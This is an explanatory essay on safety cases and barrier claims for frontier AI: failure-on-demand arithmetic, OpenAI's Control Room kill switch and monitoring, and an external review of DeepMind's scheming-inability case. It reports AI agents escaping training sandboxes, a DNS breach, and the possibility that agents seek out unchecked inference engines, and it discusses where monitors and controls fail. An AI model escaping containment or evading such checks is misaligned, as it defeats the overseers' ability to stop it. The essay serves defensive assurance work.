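# Safety barriers in AI assurance cases: justifying a claim that they are reliable, and when to reopen it

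## Safety cases, barriers and the arithmetic of risk

A safety case (or assurance case) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and defence contractors have written such cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI systems have adopted the method since 2024. Much of the argument usually depends on barriers working when something goes wrong. A barrier is a physical, technical or human measure meant to stop a hazardous event or limit its harm. For an AI system, it might be a network with no route to the internet, a monitor that halts a suspicious job, or a switch that cuts the power.

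The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be shown to be true or false. The guide's example is the claim that a barrier, the reactor fuel, keeps its integrity and so holds in the fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, calculations and operating records, and the argument explains why these facts are enough to support the claim.

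The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to skip. Suppose engineers launch ten thousand connection attempts from inside a sandbox (a closed environment in which a model's code runs) and every attempt fails. This supports the claim that agents cannot reach the internet only to the extent that the attempts resemble what a capable agent would try, and engineers cannot determine that from the test log alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published AI example that places evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

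*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer must state the conditions under which the argument holds, and that the system should count as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A list of good practices is not enough, because the case has to be about the outcome.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly demonstrated safety by complying with design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised the suspicion that compliance did not make anyone examine the system as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on the question and critics think they can create a false sense of assurance.

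AI developers' simplest argument for safety, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, is becoming harder to make. Buhl and colleagues wrote that for systems with much more dangerous capabilities, a developer could argue instead that effective safeguards are in place or that the model will not use those capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For hacking at least, the simplest argument was then hard to make. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warns that risks now emerge during development itself, which is earlier than the stage most AI safety cases have covered.

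OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", because the company doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

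Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" more than the method. In their account, developers test a finished model, find nothing alarming and argue from that result that it is safe, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. The method should be easiest to apply to barriers such as a network perimeter, which is engineered and whose design an inspector can examine without understanding a neural network. It is harder to predict what the agents behind the perimeter will try.

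### What relying on a barrier means

A demand is an occasion on which the barrier has to act. Network isolation faces a demand whenever an agent tries to open a connection it should not have. An emergency power cut faces a demand only when someone calls for it, which may never happen.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a barrier fails when a demand occurs. A PFD of 0.001 means an average of one failure per thousand demands from any cause, including a defect, a wrong setting or a service outage. Because PFD is measured per demand and not per year, a barrier with a high PFD can go decades without an accident if no demand arises.

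Credit is the reduction in risk attributed to a barrier in a safety case. If a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 is accepted for the barrier, the frequency of the hazardous event may be divided by a thousand. This credit requires a barrier claim, which is a claim that a named barrier performs a stated function, with a stated PFD, under stated conditions.

Reopening the claim means no longer relying on it until someone has re-examined it and either accepted it again, revised it or withdrawn it. British nuclear operators must update their safety cases to reflect plant modifications, new research and incidents, including those at other companies. OpenAI's September guidelines contain a more direct rule, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If staff find a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security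 vulnerability, they must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training runs.

The PFD has to cover the whole barrier, including the slow and human parts. In monitoring with shutdown, something must notice the behaviour, someone or something must decide to intervene, and a mechanism must then stop the job. OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that authorises each request for model output in the company's research clusters, handles the last step. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that it prevents further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

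The earlier steps take longer. In August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour could therefore pass before the pause even if both targets were met. A safety case that credits this barrier needs a reason to think that an agent cannot do the relevant harm in that time.

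None of these times is a PFD, either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent benchmark results for Control Room and no count of the jobs it has terminated. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often Control Room would fail.

### Hardwired, independent, or merely separate

People use the phrase "outside the model" for three properties that give very different grounds for trust.

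A hardwired barrier acts through fixed circuits or physical effects, without relying on software that anyone can reprogram during operation. For example, a relay that opens when an operator turns a key is hardwired.

Two barriers are independent, for a given kind of demand, if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. It therefore makes little sense to call a barrier independent without naming the other barrier.

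Separate software is a program that runs apart from the model or from the job it supervises. Control Room, for example, works at the inference layer, the software that runs the model and returns its output, because OpenAI considers the researchers' own job code too scattered and changeable to host critical protections. It is also fail-closed, meaning that the inference layer denies every request if the service becomes unavailable. These features do not make it hardwired, since someone with the right permissions could still alter the code. Whether it is independent of the network isolation depends instead on what the two share, such as administrators, credentials or machines. In July 2026, according to CIOL, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure.

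The confusion probably arises because one object in a chemical plant often has all three properties. A spring-loaded relief valve contains no program, is separate from the control computer, and opens under pressure even if the computer has crashed. In a data centre, a barrier may have some of these properties without the others. Two power relays may both be hardwired yet depend on a signal from the same monitoring program, so one crash disables both. Conversely, a monitor with its own machines, credentials and administrators may be largely independent of the network isolation even though it is entirely software.

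The term "kill switch" makes matters worse because it is used for both software and hardware. CIOL used it for Control Room, which is software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wanted kill switches in the hardware itself, as TechRadar reported in *'The models are really devious'*. He complained that much safety work is in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". A reader who finds the term in a safety case should ask which one it refers to.

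### Where AI barriers sit

It helps to sort AI barriers by position, because position largely determines what can defeat them.

Some barriers are in the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests and to stay within its authorised task. The same model creates the hazard, so a flaw in its training can both produce a dangerous attempt and remove the restraint against it.

Other barriers sit around the model, where classifiers and monitors inspect what it computes, writes and does. In OpenAI's version, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass concerns to automated investigators, which examine its tool use and available reasoning. Help Net Security reports that this takes an estimated 20% extra computing power relative to the inference being monitored. These barriers depend on the model showing some sign of a problem.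 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat.

The layers beneath the model are the sandbox, the virtual machine that separates a job from the underlying computer, and the network perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. The threat to these layers is the model's technical skill, which grows with each generation. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, and it has concluded from the July incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

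The outermost barriers are physical, such as an interlock that prevents equipment from running unless a condition holds, a power cut, or an unplugged cable. An agent cannot connect a cable by rewriting code. But a power cut stops good work along with bad, so operators may hesitate to use it, and it will not undo effects that have already reached beyond the site.

Developers rely on different positions as a model matures. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once the model has wider access in deployment, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. A barrier claim that was adequate for a training cluster may therefore be no help in assessing the same model on a customer's computer.

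### A hypothetical laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory trains AI agents in a cluster with no authorised route to the internet. Ten times a year, an agent attempts an unauthorised outbound connection. Network isolation (PFD 0.001) should block the attempt. Monitoring with shutdown (PFD 0.01) should detect any agent that gets through and stop the job before it does damage. Harm occurs when both barriers fail on the same attempt.

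If the two fail independently, the expected frequency of harm is the demand rate multiplied by both PFDs:

10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

With ten escape attempts a year, of which isolation misses one in a thousand, the laboratory should expect 0.01 escapes a year, or one a century. Monitoring misses one in a hundred of those, which leaves one harmful event in 10,000 years. This calculation credits isolation with reducing the risk by a factor of 1,000 and monitoring with a further factor of 100. If the laboratory had to withdraw the credit for isolation and rely on monitoring alone, it should expect harm once in ten years.

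The demand rate of ten attempts a year already reflects whatever restraint the agents learned in training. The laboratory may not multiply it by a further factor for "the model usually refuses", because that would count the same barrier twice.

Whether 0.0001 is low enough depends on what counts as harm. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The laboratory would stay below that threshold only if fewer than one in a thousand of its harmful escapes led to such an event, which would need a separate argument.

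The calculation assumes a demand rate, a PFD for each barrier, and independence between barriers. These assumptions correspond closely to what the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks British nuclear inspectors to consider when they assess layered protection: whether the operator has given priority to reducing the number of demands, preventing a layer from failing when challenged, and preventing the failure of one barrier from causing another to fail. Evidence can overturn any of the three assumptions, and the result changes substantially when it does.

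| What the laboratory learns | New calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the base figures stand | 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |
| Agents make 1,000 attempts a year | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 | once in 100 years |
| Isolation fails on one attempt in ten | 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 | once in 100 years |
| Monitoring misses half of all escapes, because what defeats isolation often disables monitoring too | 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 | once in 200 years |

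The demand rate is the easiest figure to overlook because it depends on the agents and the workload rather than on the barriers. If the laboratory runs a hundred times as many agents that behave the same way, its risk rises a hundredfold even though both barriers are unchanged. A more capable model may raise both the demand rate, by making more attempts, and the barriers' probability of failure, by making better ones. Relief valves don't face this second problem, because pressure surges don't adapt to a valve's weak points.

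A real incident shows what evidence about a PFD can look like. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. Network isolation had failed on demand, and the monitoring behind it had worked. On the hypothetical laboratory's base figures, isolation should fail about once a century. If isolation failed in the first year, it could be bad luck, but it would be more likely that the PFD was wrong from the start.

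In nuclear practice, even a figure that passes such tests is not enough on its own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors not to accept that an operator has practically eliminated a large release of radioactivity merely because the calculated probability meets a target. The operator must also substantiate its claims about the equipment and people involved.

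## Stating what the barrier must do and when the claim holds

The hypothetical laboratory credits its network isolation with a PFD of 0.001, but nobody can check that claim from the number alone. Before reading any test results, an inspector would want to know what counts as a failure, which attempts the figure covers and how long it remains valid. A complete barrier claim has eight parts, in this order: function, demands, response time, safe state, PFD, validity conditions, expiry date and owner.

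### The parts of a barrier claim

The function is what the barrier does, written as an action that either happens or doesn't. "The firewall blocks all traffic from an agent's sandbox to any address outside the cluster" is better than "The cluster is isolated", which is too vague, because it leaves less room to argue about whether the barrier failed. Suppose an agent smuggles a message out inside DNS lookups, which the firewall permits so that ordinary software can run. The barrier has failed under the first wording, but under the second the network team can maintain that isolation worked as configured.

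The claim must also describe the demands, because a PFD is an average over some population of attempts. Suppose the laboratory's isolation misses one accidental attempt in 10,000 (an installer trying to fetch an update, say) but one deliberate attempt in ten. If 1% of all attempts are deliberate, the overall PFD is:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

That is roughly the figure the laboratory claims. Then it brings in a new model, and half the attempts are deliberate:

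0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05

Isolation now fails about 45 times as often, although the firewall has not changed. A claim that did not specify the demands would still give the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as 0.001.

Response time has to cover the whole period from the dangerous event to the point where the danger ends. If an agent can copy a set of passwords out of the cluster in ten minutes, a shutdown that reliably takes effect after an hour fails on every such demand.

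The safe state is the condition the barrier must put the system in. For a gas burner, it is a closed fuel valve. It is less obvious for an AI agent, which may have started programs and collected passwords before anyone intervened. Stopping only the model leaves those programs running and those passwords valid. If the claim doesn't specify the safe state, staff may close an incident too early.

A safety case can't take numerical credit for a barrier without a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Calling the barrier "highly reliable" is not enough, because one reader will take that to mean one failure in a hundred demands and another one in a million, and no run of failures would clearly contradict it.

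A validity condition is a fact about the system or its setting that must stay true for the claim to hold. For network isolation, one condition might be that no machine in the cluster is also connected to the internet. Another might be that no model in the cluster is better at hacking than the models engineers used to test the firewall. Each condition needs a check, such as a nightly scan for new connections. Otherwise, an engineer can break a condition by adding a shared file server, and managers may still be citing the claim months later.

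Validity conditions cover only the changes that somebody foresaw, so the claim also needs an expiry date. For AI systems, it makes sense for the claim to expire on a set date or when a new model arrives, whichever comes first. Without an expiry date, a claim that managers accepted for last year's agents carries over to this year's by default.

The owner is a named person who keeps the claim up to date and has the authority to stop relying on it. Established practice has a similar role, the "risk owner" or duty holder, who, according to Feakins and colleagues, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Unclear authority can delay the response to an alert. CIOL reports that in OpenAI's September DNS incident, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, amid confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically.

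### Control Room written out as a claim

OpenAI has described how its Control Room works in enough detail for an outsider to attempt a barrier claim. The company announced the system on 9 November 2026 in *Control Room*, and Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives a full account of the mechanism.

A research job gets an identifier from Control Room when it starts. Each time it needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine running that model, and the engine checks with Control Room before answering. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction with that identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and every engine then refuses its requests, whichever model it uses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store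 of recent authorisations that lets the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

In the eight-part form, the claim looks like this:

| Part | What OpenAI's description supports | What the public account leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Function | After a stop instruction, all research inference engines refuse the job's requests for model output | Nothing essential |
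| Demands | Stop instructions from researchers or monitoring systems, for any research job | How many instructions to expect, and whether they include jobs whose agents are trying to evade the check |
| Response time | At most 35 seconds from receipt of the instruction | Time from the dangerous event to the decision to stop |
| Safe state | The stopped job gets no more model output; if Control Room is down, no job gets any | What happens to programs that the agent has already started |
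| PFD | No figure | The PFD, and test results that would allow an estimate |
| Validity conditions | All research inference passes through engines that check with Control Room | Coverage: the measured share of inference that does so |
| Expiry date | None | A date, or an event such as a new model |
| Owner | None | A named person or post |

Incomplete coverage limits how low the PFD can be. OpenAI intends Control Room to cover all inference in its research infrastructure, and its method of enforcing this is reasonable. According to Diario TI, AI agents and ordinary programs continuously search for engines that someone has launched without Control Room or with the check switched off, by accident or on purpose. Outsiders would learn a good deal from how many such engines the searches find and how long each had been running. If 1% of jobs ran on unchecked engines and stop instructions fell evenly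 across jobs, Control Room would fail on at least 1% of those instructions, even if the central service never failed. The failure rate would be higher if agents trying to keep running sought out the unchecked engines, as they would have reason to do. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent security assessment showing that it has closed every route around the check.

Failing closed protects against an outage of the central service, including one that an attacker causes, but not against an engine that never contacts the service. When it made the announcement, OpenAI had this behaviour running on all research jobs with frontier models and expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. A claim dated 9 November would therefore have had to list as an exception any research jobs without frontier models that the rollout had not yet reached. It would also have had to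 exclude the systems that serve customers, which Control Room does not cover. OpenAI considers those systems centralised enough to take a model offline quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no times.

The 35 seconds do not cover the time from event to decision, which includes the hour that OpenAI's August targets allowed between a concern surfacing and a pause. A monitor can now send the stop instruction itself if it rates the problem as severe enough, which could save most of that hour. How often and how quickly monitors do this is not public.

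The wording of the demand also matters here. If no monitor notices an escape, nobody sends an instruction, so Control Room has faced no demand and has not failed. A safety case that credited Control Room alone would miss such an escape entirely. It needs a claim for the whole chain. Suppose that monitoring misses one dangerous event in 100, that the decision comes too late in one of every 20 events it does catch, and that Control Room fails on one instruction in 10,000. The PFD of the chain is then:

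1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.06

Nearly all of this comes from late decisions and missed events. Cutting Control Room's delay from 35 seconds to zero would barely change it, unless the agents could do their damage within those 35 seconds.

Monitoring also has a limited scope. In August, OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations with models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all tool use by the stronger Astra. Under those rules, a job with a weaker model could have no monitor to trigger a stop, even if it ran on engines that check with Control Room.

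The safe state is narrower than "stops the job" suggests. CIOL explains that after Control Room withdraws its authorisation, the research process can get no more output from the model but may keep running. A script that an agent had already started could presumably keep running too, and another barrier would have to deal with it.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Raj and Diario TI report the rule, but neither reports who approves the cases or whether a job without an approved case can still get an identifier from Control Room. If the records are good, staff who lost confidence in a barrier could look up every running job whose safety case relied on it and stop those jobs by identifier.

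### An external review at Google DeepMind

Outside reviewers found similar gaps in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method of building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The reviewers first read the case separately, so as not to influence one another. They then drew up their own account of how the model could cause harm, searched each step of the argument for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and wrote three counter-cases.

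The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. This is an argument from inability, meaning that it relies on the model being unable to carry out the harmful plan rather than on a barrier stopping it.

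The reviewers could not establish what system the argument was about. Google DeepMind had not provided a system model, which would describe the parts of the system and how they fit together. The "AI model" might have been the language model alone or might have included memory, tools and guardrails. The setting was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android.

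There was also no classification of criticality, which grades how much rigour a safety argument needs. The reviewers assessed it themselves from the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it, and controllability, meaning how well people could control a dangerous situation. They also had to define severe harm, and chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Because harm could reach that scale, exposure could be wide and control was uncertain, they concluded that criticality was high. A barrier's criticality determines whether a PFD of 0.01 is adequate or the developer needs a far lower one.

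The reviewers noticed that the developer was working to build the abilities whose absence the case relied on, because situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful. Yet under Google DeepMind's published rule, if a model stayed below an alert threshold, later models also counted as below it until the next regular round of testing. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state and justify how long a case stays valid, and to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. In a barrier claim, these are the expiry date and the validity conditions.

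The findings apply to barriers because a barrier claim for an AI system usually includes an inability claim. Control Room works only while agents cannot disable the check or start an engine of their own, and network isolation works only while they cannot find a gap in it. Each new model puts those assumptions in doubt, as well as Google DeepMind's. The reviewers argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves justify a high-criticality decision. This objection applies less fully to barriers, because engineers can, for example, read a firewall's rules as well as test it.

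The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital as one counter-example to the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release there sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. OpenAI's August response-time targets would have allowed such an event to finish before anyone had to pause it. The case also shows why the demands should include plain mistakes.

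The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had a system model and a criticality analysis that it did not publish. They also could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for deployment, which is a severe test if it was only research. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to one company.

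### Borrowing from established practice

Feakins and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature, arguing that writers on AI safety cases have given too little attention to the earlier work on which a safety case rests. In established practice, engineers first define the system and its setting, identify the events that could cause harm, assess the likelihood and severity of each, and decide how much risk is tolerable. From this they work out the derived safety requirements, which state what each part of the system must achieve.

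For the hypothetical laboratory, the derivation is short. Suppose it decides that it can tolerate harm 0.0001 times a year. With ten attempts a year and a PFD of 0.01 for monitoring with shutdown, and assuming as before that the two barriers fail independently, isolation must achieve:

0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.001

Engineers can then design the cluster to meet the required figure of 0.001. A laboratory that instead builds the cluster, tests it and records whatever PFD the tests support may discover too late that this PFD is too high. Industrial engineers often express such a target as a safety integrity level, a standard grade of required risk reduction. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart in the capability and safety levels that AI developers set for themselves, but no industry standard supports these levels, and safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

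Feakins and colleagues also want developers to record who accepts the risk that remains. They give the example of work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research on a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A developer can document this decision in a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the action taken on each. Developers already publish much of the underlying information in their safety reports, but Feakins and colleagues warn that without such a process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

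They also object to dividing a safety case into one case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect hazards at another. Barrier claims carry some of the same risk. For example, a team can write an excellent claim for Control Room and still leave nobody responsible for the time between an alert and a stop instruction.

Developers can reasonably reply that established practice assumes stable designs, which AI lacks. An aircraft engine stays much the same for years after certification, so engineers can trace each requirement to a component and collect failure data from thousands of near-identical units. AI developers replace their models within months. A model's abilities also emerge from training rather than from a part-by-part specification, so it is hard to say which component should meet a derived requirement. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative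 methods to struggle with such uncertain systems, and they acknowledge that AI has few standards from which to derive requirements. But they think hazard analysis and explicit acceptance of risk can still transfer. They point out that if nothing transferred, the record of safety cases in other industries would be no reason to use them for AI.

The reply is much stronger for models than for barriers. OpenAI avoided an unstable design by keeping Control Room out of researchers' job code. The inference layer has only a few centrally managed code paths, so engineers can specify and test it by fairly ordinary methods. The demands on the barrier still change, because each new model may attempt things that the last one did not. The practical answer is to make model capability a validity condition, so that the claim expires when a stronger model arrives.

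This could also reduce the work that review takes. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for one round, and they leave open whether a faster cycle is possible for developers under commercial pressure to release. If a barrier's design has not changed since the last review, reviewers can spend most of their time checking whether the new model still meets the validity conditions, but only if the developer wrote those conditions down the first time.

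## Justifying a barrier by its design

A new barrier has no failure record, and a very good one may run for years without failing. Engineers still trust some barriers from the first day because of their design. For example, a relief valve in a chemical plant has few parts, each with known ways of failing, and pressure alone opens it.

Much of this reasoning appears in *Safety systems* (2024), another of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guides for its inspectors. It defines a safety system as one that acts in response to a fault. An example is an interlock that keeps a shield door shut while gamma radiation behind it is high. Such a system has no role in normal operation, so ordinary work could carry on without it. The hypothetical laboratory's firewall would fail this check if it also carried the cluster's everyday traffic, because staff would keep changing its settings for ordinary reasons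 and any of those changes could open a gap.

ONR strongly prefers a safety system to have a single purpose, because faults in any other functions can spread to the safety function. If a safeguard is part of the control system whose failures it guards against, one failure could both start the accident and disable the protection. Inspectors should then give the safeguard no credit unless the operator can show that the shared parts do no harm.

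The guide also recommends that a sensor measure the dangerous condition as directly as possible. Engineers may detect flow in a pipe by measuring the pressure difference across a plate inside it, but they need a special justification to infer it from the pump's speed. For network isolation, the equivalent is to count packets on the cable instead of reading a log that the agent's own machine produces. According to the guide, a safety system that has acted should stay in the safe state until a person resets it. If an isolated network reconnected automatically when traffic looked normal, an agent could try again.

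### How Sandia came to distrust ordinary components

Nuclear weapons are the fullest example of safety by design, because their designers cannot wait for failures and learn from them. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete American weapon, therefore had to find an argument that did not depend on failure statistics.

In early bombs, crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how this changed in the late 1950s, when weapons began to leave the factory with the material sealed inside. Safety then depended on switches and sensors. Many of the switches ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which a loose wire could also supply in a crash. The sensors detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real bombing run, but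 a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft is exposed to much the same conditions.

In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up in flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage, but the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. A Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe, and that the same kind of switch had been found in the wrong position during flight on other weapons.

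Officials were also unable to agree on what "safe" meant. Agencies quoted probabilities that might refer to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a weapon's lifetime. Some included the chance that an accident would happen at all, while others assumed that it had. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter with two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

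- in normal storage and use, no more than one in a billion per weapon lifetime;
- in accidents and other abnormal conditions, no more than one in a million per accident or exposure.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. They remain in force in the U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved on 5 August 2026. The accident limit is effectively a PFD, with the accident as the demand, so a designer can argue that the weapon meets it without predicting how often bombers crash.

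At about the same time, Sandia set up a safety group, which found that nobody could tell whether existing weapons met the limits. Accidents were too few and too varied for statistical analysis, so the engineers exposed components to fire and other accident conditions. According to Weaver, the results shocked even them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impact could force switches closed. The group displayed the damaged hardware in a "burned board room" to convince managers and visiting officials.

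*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) lists some of the assumptions that earlier designers had made without technical support. For example, they expected that soldered joints would separate in a fire and that short circuits to ground would leave the weapon a dud. But some short circuits led to further, more dangerous faults. Sandia concluded that hardware might not protect anyone in an accident unless it was designed for accident conditions.

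### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

The resulting approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, aims to keep a weapon safe even in accidents that nobody foresaw. Donnell defines a weapon as having assured safety if no energy that could set it off reaches its critical parts before the weapon is permanently inoperable.

Isolation keeps those parts away from dangerous energy. The detonators and firing circuit sit inside an exclusion region, a metal enclosure that keeps out lightning and stray current. But the weapon has to work when the president orders its use, so the enclosure needs a gate, called a strong link. This is a switch that withstands severe accidents and stays in its safe position if damage eventually destroys it.

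Incompatibility means that the strong link opens only to a signal that accidents do not produce. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) says, for example, that designers should avoid 440-volt three-phase power as an enabling signal, because it is a common commercial supply. Designers instead use a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. If the strong link receives any other pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, weapons typically have two strong links with different patterns. One responds to human intent, and its pattern is not stored in the weapon, so a person must enter it. The other responds to the weapon's flight path.

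Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. A strong link will weaken in a long enough fuel fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently before the strong link does. It might contain a material that melts at a far lower temperature than the strong link can withstand. Designers try to place the two links close together so that they heat up together. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between an ice cream bar and a steel padlock.

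The weak link makes the argument unusually strong because the argument depends on which of two parts fails first, and hardly at all on how the fire behaves. Engineers can measure a melting point on a small sample, and they don't need to know how hot the fire will get, how long it will burn or what started it. This helps with accidents such as one in 1964, when a B-58 carrying five weapons slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire. The weapons went through severe cold and then intense heat, a combination the original designers had not anticipated.

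Independence lets designers combine modest figures into a very small one. In Wolfgang's example, an enabling signal has to pass an ordinary safety switch and two strong links, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In normal conditions all three protect the weapon:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

In an accident, designers assume that the ordinary switch is lost, which leaves the two strong links:

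0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

If there is also a fire, the strong links will eventually become less reliable than claimed, but the weak link will have melted by then. A single switch with a failure probability of one in a million would be simpler in theory, but engineers could hardly verify that probability. They would need to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than they would ever build for the weapons themselves. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs become more complex.

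Tests are still useful, mainly for checking computer models and confirming that parts behave as designed, but they cannot justify the safety claim on their own. Donnell points out that realistic accident tests destroy the hardware, cost too much and sometimes need facilities that do not exist. Even an unlimited number of tests would not cover every possible accident. Designers alone must therefore prove the weapon safe, while reviewers look for faults in the proof. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories show independent assessors working throughout a weapon's life, with funding and managers separate from the designers'. Donnell concedes that some part of every design falls short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

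The approach also had opponents, because anything that can stop a weapon from going off by accident can also stop it from working in war. The Army had resisted an extra switch in the late 1950s for that reason. Retrofits were also expensive. More than two decades after Sandia first recommended the new architecture, only half of the stockpile had it.

For AI, the largest limitation of these figures is that they are about accidents. With strong links, the chance that lightning or static electricity will produce the right pattern is far below one in a million. The Department of Energy covers deliberate misuse in separate standards, with measures such as guards, personnel checks and use controls. An AI agent that tries to escape could search for the right pattern deliberately, as an intruder would, so a safety case cannot use Sandia's figures for it. For example, a code that restores internet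 access may be impossible to produce by chance and still give no protection if it is in a file the agent can read.

### Reactor protection

In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut down the chain reaction, the protection system cuts the current and the rods fall in under gravity. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. A broken cable or a dead power supply has the same effect as a deliberate shutdown, so many failures of the protection system leave the reactor safe, though they cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

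Some failures are still dangerous. If a switch's contacts weld together, current keeps flowing to the magnets, and a sensor stuck at a normal reading never triggers a shutdown. Engineers have to find these cases, design against them and test for them. Some safety functions also can't work by switching something off. The core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and cooling pumps need power to remove it. "Fail-safe" therefore applies only to a particular part failing in a particular way, and a safety case should list the failures it covers.

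When Britain built Sizewell B, which entered commercial operation in 1995, it had to decide how far to trust software to protect the reactor. In June 1989 an MP asked whether the reactor would depend solely on computers for its safety. The minister replied that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and that there would also be a non-computerised secondary system (Hansard, 1989). *The engineering specification, design and implementation of the Sizewell B reactor* (Percival and Bradbury, 1992) explains that each system has its own sensors, logic and switchgear for shutting down the reactor, and that each can also start the emergency equipment.

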